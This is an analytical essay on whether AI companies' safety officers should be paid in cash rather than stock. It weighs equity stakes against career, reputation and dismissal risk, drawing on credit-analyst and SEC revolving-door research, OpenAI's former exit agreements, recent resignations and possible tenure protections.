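Tax can make selling look more expensive than it is. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, according to Cameron, so nearly all of the value of an $83 share is gain. Someone who exercised at that price and sold $1 million of shares would have a gain of about $965,000, and a 45% tax on that gain would be about $434,000.

But the employee would owe much of that tax whenever they sold, so selling early mostly costs them what they could have earned on the tax money in the meantime. If they would otherwise have waited five years and could earn 5% a year, paying the tax now costs them about $94,000, or less than a tenth of the sale. It would cost more if waiting would have qualified them for a lower tax rate.

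A company can't offer the tax deferral available to US officials, but it could pay its officers a fixed sum to cover the cost of selling early. For an officer with $10 million of such shares, the payment would be about $940,000, plus the tax on that payment.

No fixed payment would undo the regret of selling equity just before a large rise. A recruit who sells may also lose the new job. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still settling in. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration forced Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

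Someone who sold their stock to take such a job and then lost the job couldn't buy the shares back at the price they sold at. A company that requires safety officers to sell could reduce this risk by guaranteeing them several years' pay. The guarantee would also make it more expensive to remove an officer whose conclusions the company disliked.

### Unequal pay

Paying safety officers differently from their colleagues could cause resentment on both sides. The officers might envy their colleagues when the share price soars, and the colleagues might be angry after the officers make a costly decision about a safety threshold. The anger is probably more dangerous, because it would come just when the officers needed those colleagues to carry out the decision.

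Mills reported in August 2026 that Anthropic doesn't let candidates negotiate their pay. That might help, because a cash scale for safety officers would apply to everyone in the role and nobody would suspect a private deal. But a candidate who wanted cash instead of equity to avoid a conflict of interest probably couldn't get it unless the company changed its policy.

### Does lower pay select for better motives?

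Some people might see a pay cut as useful, because someone who accepts $500,000 when they could earn $1.9 million probably cares about the work and may be harder to sway with money later.

But a pay cut also favors people who are already rich, and in this field many of them got rich from AI stock that they may still own. A researcher with children and no savings might turn the job down even if money would never affect their reading of a test result. Joe Carlsmith also worries that lower pay would send able people to jobs building more capable models. His concern fits the finding that companies which paid their accountants relatively well tended to publish better financial reports.

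Paying safety staff cash worth as much as the stock, including a premium for expected growth, would avoid most of these problems, but a candidate's choice of cash would reveal little about their motives. If every candidate could choose between cash and stock of equal value, those most optimistic about the share price would tend to take the stock, leaving the cash to the doubters. A company might well want some doubters judging its models, but someone can think the shares are overpriced without worrying about safety.

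Anthropic tries to judge candidates' motives by asking about them in a culture interview, which every candidate has with an employee the company chooses for the task. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script.

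The question is sensible, since a safety officer might one day have to make that choice, but candidates can easily fake an answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and anyone who reads the news can now prepare for this question. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. If Anthropic rejects people for saying so, it may favour candidates who hide their interest in money over those who admit it.

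Anthropic's leaders evidently think motives matter. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a person who spoke to Mills. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that he has also asked new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. That request would make little sense if they had all simply taken the highest offer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more mixed workforce of true believers, effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls".

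### Whether newly rich staff leave or speak up

Equity also affects who stays. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) also named retention as a risk. It is too early to tell whether they will leave, because most employees can't yet sell most of their shares. OpenAI's staff have had longer to leave with their money, but there don't seem to be good public figures on how many of the 600 or more who sold shares in October 2025 have left.

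There is just as little evidence that wealth makes people speak more freely. Jacob Coxon spoke out after giving up his equity, and Evan Hubinger did so while presumably keeping his, so neither case shows that getting rich made someone more outspoken.

Long-serving employees could become the cheapest safety officers to recruit without equity, if they don't leave once they are wealthy. After the lock-ups end in the spring of 2027, many of them will be able to sell all their vested shares and live comfortably on a cash salary. They would know the models well and wouldn't need the company to make them rich. Anthropic would still have to exchange their unvested stock for cash and persuade them to give up any further gains from the shares.

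## Whether salary, career and reputation recreate the conflict

A safety officer who has sold every share and receives no more could still lose the job over an adverse call. The expected loss is p × C, where p is the chance of losing the job and C is the resulting loss. If p × C is usually larger than H × d, the loss on the stock that the officer avoids by selling, Adam Scholl's proposal would achieve little.

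### What the job is worth

Suppose an officer earns a $500,000 salary plus $1.5 million a year in cash in place of stock. If dismissed, the officer would spend six months out of work and then earn $500,000 a year, roughly the top of METR's pay range. Over four years, the officer would earn $8 million by staying and $1.75 million after a dismissal, so C, the loss from dismissal, is $6.25 million before tax. If an adverse call adds five percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected loss, p × C, is about $312,500.

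Whether that is more or less than the equity term depends almost entirely on how much stock the officer would otherwise hold. With the same C throughout, and a call that takes 5% off the share price:

| Stock held | Loss on the stock | Chance of dismissal that would cost as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 (a recent hire) | $25,000 | 0.4% |
| $2 million | $100,000 | 1.6% |
| $44 million (the Anthropic mean) | $2.2 million | 35% |
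| $19.9 billion (a co-founder) | About $1 billion | Even certain dismissal would cost far less |

Recent hires should therefore worry mostly about losing their jobs, while long-serving employees should worry mostly about their shares. This is a problem for Scholl, because a policy on future grants mainly affects recent hires. If p is 5%, paying the recent hire in cash instead of stock cuts their expected loss from $337,500 to $312,500, or by 7%. Someone with the mean holding would cut their expected loss by 88% by selling all their shares.

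But a recent hire who receives $1.5 million of stock a year and keeps it will have $6 million after four years, even if the price never changes, and by then the two terms are about equal. Paying in cash prevents this buildup of stock.

Most of C in this example comes from the gap between what the officer earns and what anyone else would pay. An officer paid $500,000 in total would lose only six months' pay, so p × C would be $12,500. Replacing equity with its full value in cash is the best version of the policy for recruiting, but it therefore also makes the job very expensive to lose. Stock has the same effect, which is stronger after a large rise in the share price because the officer would forfeit unvested shares worth several times what a new employer would grant.

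The 5% is a guess, and p should be a net figure, because an officer who clears a model that then causes a scandal may lose the job too. If that is more likely than being fired for causing a delay, the career term favours caution. I suspect it usually isn't, because everyone knows at once who caused a delay.

The value of p depends on investors as well as the officer's boss. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions hurt profits, the stock price will react and investors will have reason to put pressure on the company. A chief executive who has to explain the fall in the stock price can pass that pressure on to an officer who owns no stock. The decisions that would cost shareholders the most are probably also the riskiest for the officer's career.

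### Access and friends

A dismissed officer also loses access to unreleased models and to the people who build them. For someone who took the job to make AI safer, this may hurt more than the lost pay. It also gives them a respectable reason to give way, because approving a doubtful model may keep them in the job to stop a clearly dangerous one later. That might be the right decision once, but the same reasoning can be used every time, and an officer who always follows it never uses the influence they are trying to keep.

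Friendships are harder to put in the formula because they can favor either approval or refusal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. A safety officer with friends among the protesters would lose standing with them by approving a risky model, while one whose friends all work on the product would lose standing by refusing to approve it.

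Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and their friendships outside the company may once have helped offset its commercial interests. That is probably less true now that the company employs more than 5,000 people, especially since parts of the community have openly broken with it. NPR reported that Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside Anthropic, an atmosphere in which even an officer paid in cash would have to work.

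### Credit analysts and government lawyers

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Their analysts often later work for companies they have rated, which lets researchers test whether the prospect of a job affects a professional's judgment.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared departing analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. If the two agencies used to agree on a company, but an analyst rates it higher shortly before leaving to work there, the company's real prospects can't easily explain the gap, because both agencies were judging the same company. The researchers found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, with no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. Market measures of the companies' credit quality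 also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

An analyst who was generous by nature would have been generous to everyone, so this is fairly strong evidence that the job mattered. It can't show whether the analysts acted knowingly.

Elisabeth Kempf reached a more favourable conclusion about analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made by bundling many loans together. The investment banks that sell this debt often hire the analysts who rate it. In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), a summary of her research, Kempf cites the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it contrary to human nature to criticise a firm and then hope it hires you. She objects that banks may also want expertise, in which case analysts get hired by being good at rating.

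In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) linked analysts' ratings to their later careers and found that banks more often hired the accurate ones. On average, analysts who left for a bank had rated that bank's securities no less accurately than other analysts did. But according to ProMarket, their performance on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's.

The two findings are compatible if hoping for a job in general makes people careful, while the prospect of a particular job makes them lenient. This is my interpretation, and the studies looked at different kinds of debt.

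SEC lawyers provide a second test, because many leave for firms that defend companies against the SEC. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, followed 336 of the agency's lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They gauged toughness by measures such as the share of losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private firms had been tougher, apparently because fighting a case hard shows employers a lawyer's skill. Some of the cases, however, showed signs of leniency.

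A safety officer's likely next employer affects their incentives. An ambitious officer has a reason to catch real problems if governments, evaluators and rival developers compete to hire people known for doing so. But if the obvious next step is a senior job on a product team at the same company, the officer has a conflict of interest similar to that of an analyst rating a company they are about to join. An outside evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them has the same conflict, even if donors pay their entire salary.

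Promotion may matter more than any outside job. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate and not overly negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Moody's also tended to promote analysts whose rating changes gave the market new information, unless those changes caused large price falls.

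Nobody at Moody's needed to hold shares in the companies it rated to have a conflict of interest, because those companies were the agency's customers. A safety officer on a cash salary is in an uncomfortably similar position, because the AI company values being right only until being right is expensive.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave its staff a much more direct reason to keep quiet. From at least 2019 until May 2024, it required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. For many, that equity was most of what they had earned.

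Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most work. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he believed that refusing would cost him about $1.7 million of equity, roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

If OpenAI's value had fallen by 5%, Kokotajlo would have lost $85,000. Criticising the company put twenty times as much at risk. The formula's first term covers only the fraction of their stock's value that an officer loses when the price falls, but a company that can cancel the stock puts all of it at risk. This is a separate argument for cash pay, and I think it is stronger than it first appears, because a company can't easily take back a salary the employee has already spent.

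OpenAI abandoned the policy within days of its becoming public. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it, and the company said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo kept his, but he didn't know he would when he had to decide whether to sign, and a threat can work without being carried out. Nobody knows how many people signed and then held back something important, partly because the agreement forbade them to mention it.

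Some of the pressure he described didn't involve equity. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. A researcher paid in cash would presumably have faced the same pressure.

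### Departures in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon gave up a smaller sum, but more decisively, when he left Anthropic. He says he left two months before any of his equity vested. If his grant was worth about $1.5 million a year, in line with OpenAI's average, he would have received about $750,000 of stock by staying those two months. He still had his OpenAI shares, so he was probably not risking his family's security as Kokotajlo had.

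He was a researcher rather than a safety officer, and had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He wasn't protesting against being overruled. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His resignation shows that a large financial incentive to stay quiet for two months didn't stop him from speaking out, but it provides very little evidence of how he would have judged an ambiguous test result while waiting for the stock.

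David Robinson is a closer match. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

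Robinson mostly blamed the pace and habits of the work. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next, and that the trial and error it had thrived on no longer suited such capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

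If Robinson is right, changing the form of his pay would have done little, since an officer on a flat salary would have faced the same launch calendar. Some readers suspected a financial motive anyway. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Another joked that Robinson had made enough money in AI to say what he liked about it. The joke has some basis, since most of a typical four-year grant has vested after three and a half years. By the same reasoning, equity may eventually free people to speak, although only after they have stopped making the decisions.

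In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Evidently, people with salaries, careers and stock to lose had reported bad news, and their bosses had acted on it. A failed test is an easier case than an ambiguous one, but this example helps balance the resignations, because outsiders hear much more about officers who leave than about those who stay and persuade their bosses.

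OpenAI had also just parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the company had disclosed too little. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he thought it crucial to know what kind of information could justify such a serious step.

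These dismissals could mean that raising concerns at OpenAI is dangerous, or only that leaking is. Staff who remain can't be sure which, and their behaviour depends on their own estimate of p.

None of the cases gives a value for p. Estimating it would require knowing how many officers made adverse calls, including those who did so quietly, and what happened to their careers afterwards. A count of resignations leaves out people who kept quiet because of the pressure and people who never felt any.

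### Sam Altman's missing shares

In an interview published in October 2026, Altman confirmed that he held no direct equity in OpenAI, apart from a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in the startup incubator Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He is a billionaire, so his small salary can't matter much to him. Some of his other investments complicate this. He has invested in Reddit, for example, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. But on the two terms of the formula, he is one of the least exposed people in the company.

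Few people would call Sam Altman indifferent to whether OpenAI succeeds. Asked in an interview whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money, and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. A long pause in releases could take much of that away from him even if he lost no money.

He also regretted turning down the stock. He said that most people don't think about the world that way, and that his lack of equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing". People who can't see a financial motive may assume there is a hidden one. A safety officer paid in cash might meet some of the same suspicion, although a salary is a much easier explanation to believe.

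Altman's case shows that a definition based on wealth misses some strong interests. I don't think it shows that equity is unimportant, because ambition and stock can both influence the same person. Also, a chief executive is supposed to want the company to succeed, whereas a company can choose a safety officer whose ambitions depend less on its products.

### Protecting the job

A company can lower p by making the officer hard to remove, and lower C by making removal less costly. With the officer from the first example, and with invented figures for p:

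| Protection | p | C | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | $6.25 million | $312,500 |
| Two years' pay on dismissal | 5% | $2.25 million | $112,500 |
| Removal only for cause | 1% | $6.25 million | $62,500 |
| Both | 1% | $2.25 million | $22,500 |

With both protections, the officer's career stake is slightly smaller than the $25,000 that a recent hire would lose on $500,000 of stock.

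If a safety officer can be removed only for cause, the company has to show misconduct or incompetence, ideally to someone other than the executive whose launch the officer delayed. European law has two precedents. The banking directive that regulates control staff's pay also forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job. Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over removing a safety officer. The trustees would be well suited to this because judging whether a dismissal is fair takes less technical knowledge than judging a model.

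Jared Kaplan hardly needs this protection. His co-founder's stake gives him little reason to fear for his livelihood, and his conflict lies almost wholly in the shares. A hired officer on a cash salary would have no shares but might fear losing the job, which is an easier problem for a company to fix.

Severance has to stay below C. An officer who would receive more than $6.25 million on dismissal would profit from getting fired, and might become too quick to raise alarms. The company must also pay severance without requiring silence in return, or it would repeat OpenAI's exit agreement with cash in place of stock.

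A fixed term protects an officer until it nears its end. If the chief executive can renew the appointment, the officer has a reason to please them in the final year. A single long term removes that reason, but the officer still has to find another job, and the analysts Kempf studied did worse in their last year. Paying the officer for some months after the term, while they look for work, would help.

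Banning safety officers from certain later jobs, the obvious response to the evidence on credit analysts, would give them more to lose from dismissal, because they would have fewer places to go. It would also remove the incentive to build a reputation for accuracy, and that incentive seems to have made some analysts and SEC lawyers better at their work. A milder American law requires rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company that the analyst helped to rate, and to review the ratings that analyst worked on. An AI company could do the same whenever an evaluator moves to a product team, starting with the evaluator's assessments from the last year, where bias is most likely.

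Reporting lines are a harder choice. When Johannes Heidecke left as OpenAI's head of safety systems, Mia Glaese took charge across both research and safety, WIRED reported. Mark Chen, who runs OpenAI's research, said that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. He has a point, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can't change much. But under this arrangement, the person who decides the evaluators' promotions is also responsible for research progress. A company could keep the evaluators inside the research teams day to day and let a board committee, ideally one whose members hold no stock, decide their pay, promotion and dismissal.

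Anthropic has separate protections for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It expanded them in February 2026, adding more channels for reports and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is a good idea, since people often aren't sure that what they have seen is a breach and don't want to accuse a colleague by mistake. But a policy against retaliation for reporting violations doesn't obviously help an officer who thinks a model has crossed a vague threshold when the chief executive sincerely disagrees, because nobody has violated anything.

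Ordinary whistleblower law has a similar gap. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California filled part of the gap in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is close to a definition of a safety officer. If they see a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate.

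If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That should lower p. But the permitted recipients don't include journalists or outside safety groups, so this protection would not have covered what OpenAI's three researchers allegedly did. A court can also reverse a dismissal much more easily than it can detect that someone has stopped getting interesting work.

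### What this means for cash pay

Replacing an officer's stock with the same value in cash removes the pressure from unvested shares and leaves the career pressure roughly where it was, because an officer paid in stock has the same job to lose. The career objection would defeat cash pay if removing the stock made the career stake correspondingly larger, but it generally doesn't. Advisers on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients, which is a reason to expect some bias to remain under cash pay, but it doesn't justify adding more by paying in stock.

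The objection does show that paying safety officers in cash doesn't fully solve the problem. The officer in the first example would still expect to lose $312,500 from an adverse call, and a promotion system like the one at Moody's could influence even an officer who was certain of keeping the job. Protecting officers' tenure would cost the company little, because it pays severance only if it dismisses someone. Dismissing all 30 officers in the earlier estimate, with two years' pay each, would cost $120 million.

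Tenure can't substitute for cash either, because an officer whom nobody can fire still loses money when the price of their shares falls. I would secure a recent hire's job before worrying much about the form of their pay, but I would start with the shares for someone who held stock through Anthropic's rise.
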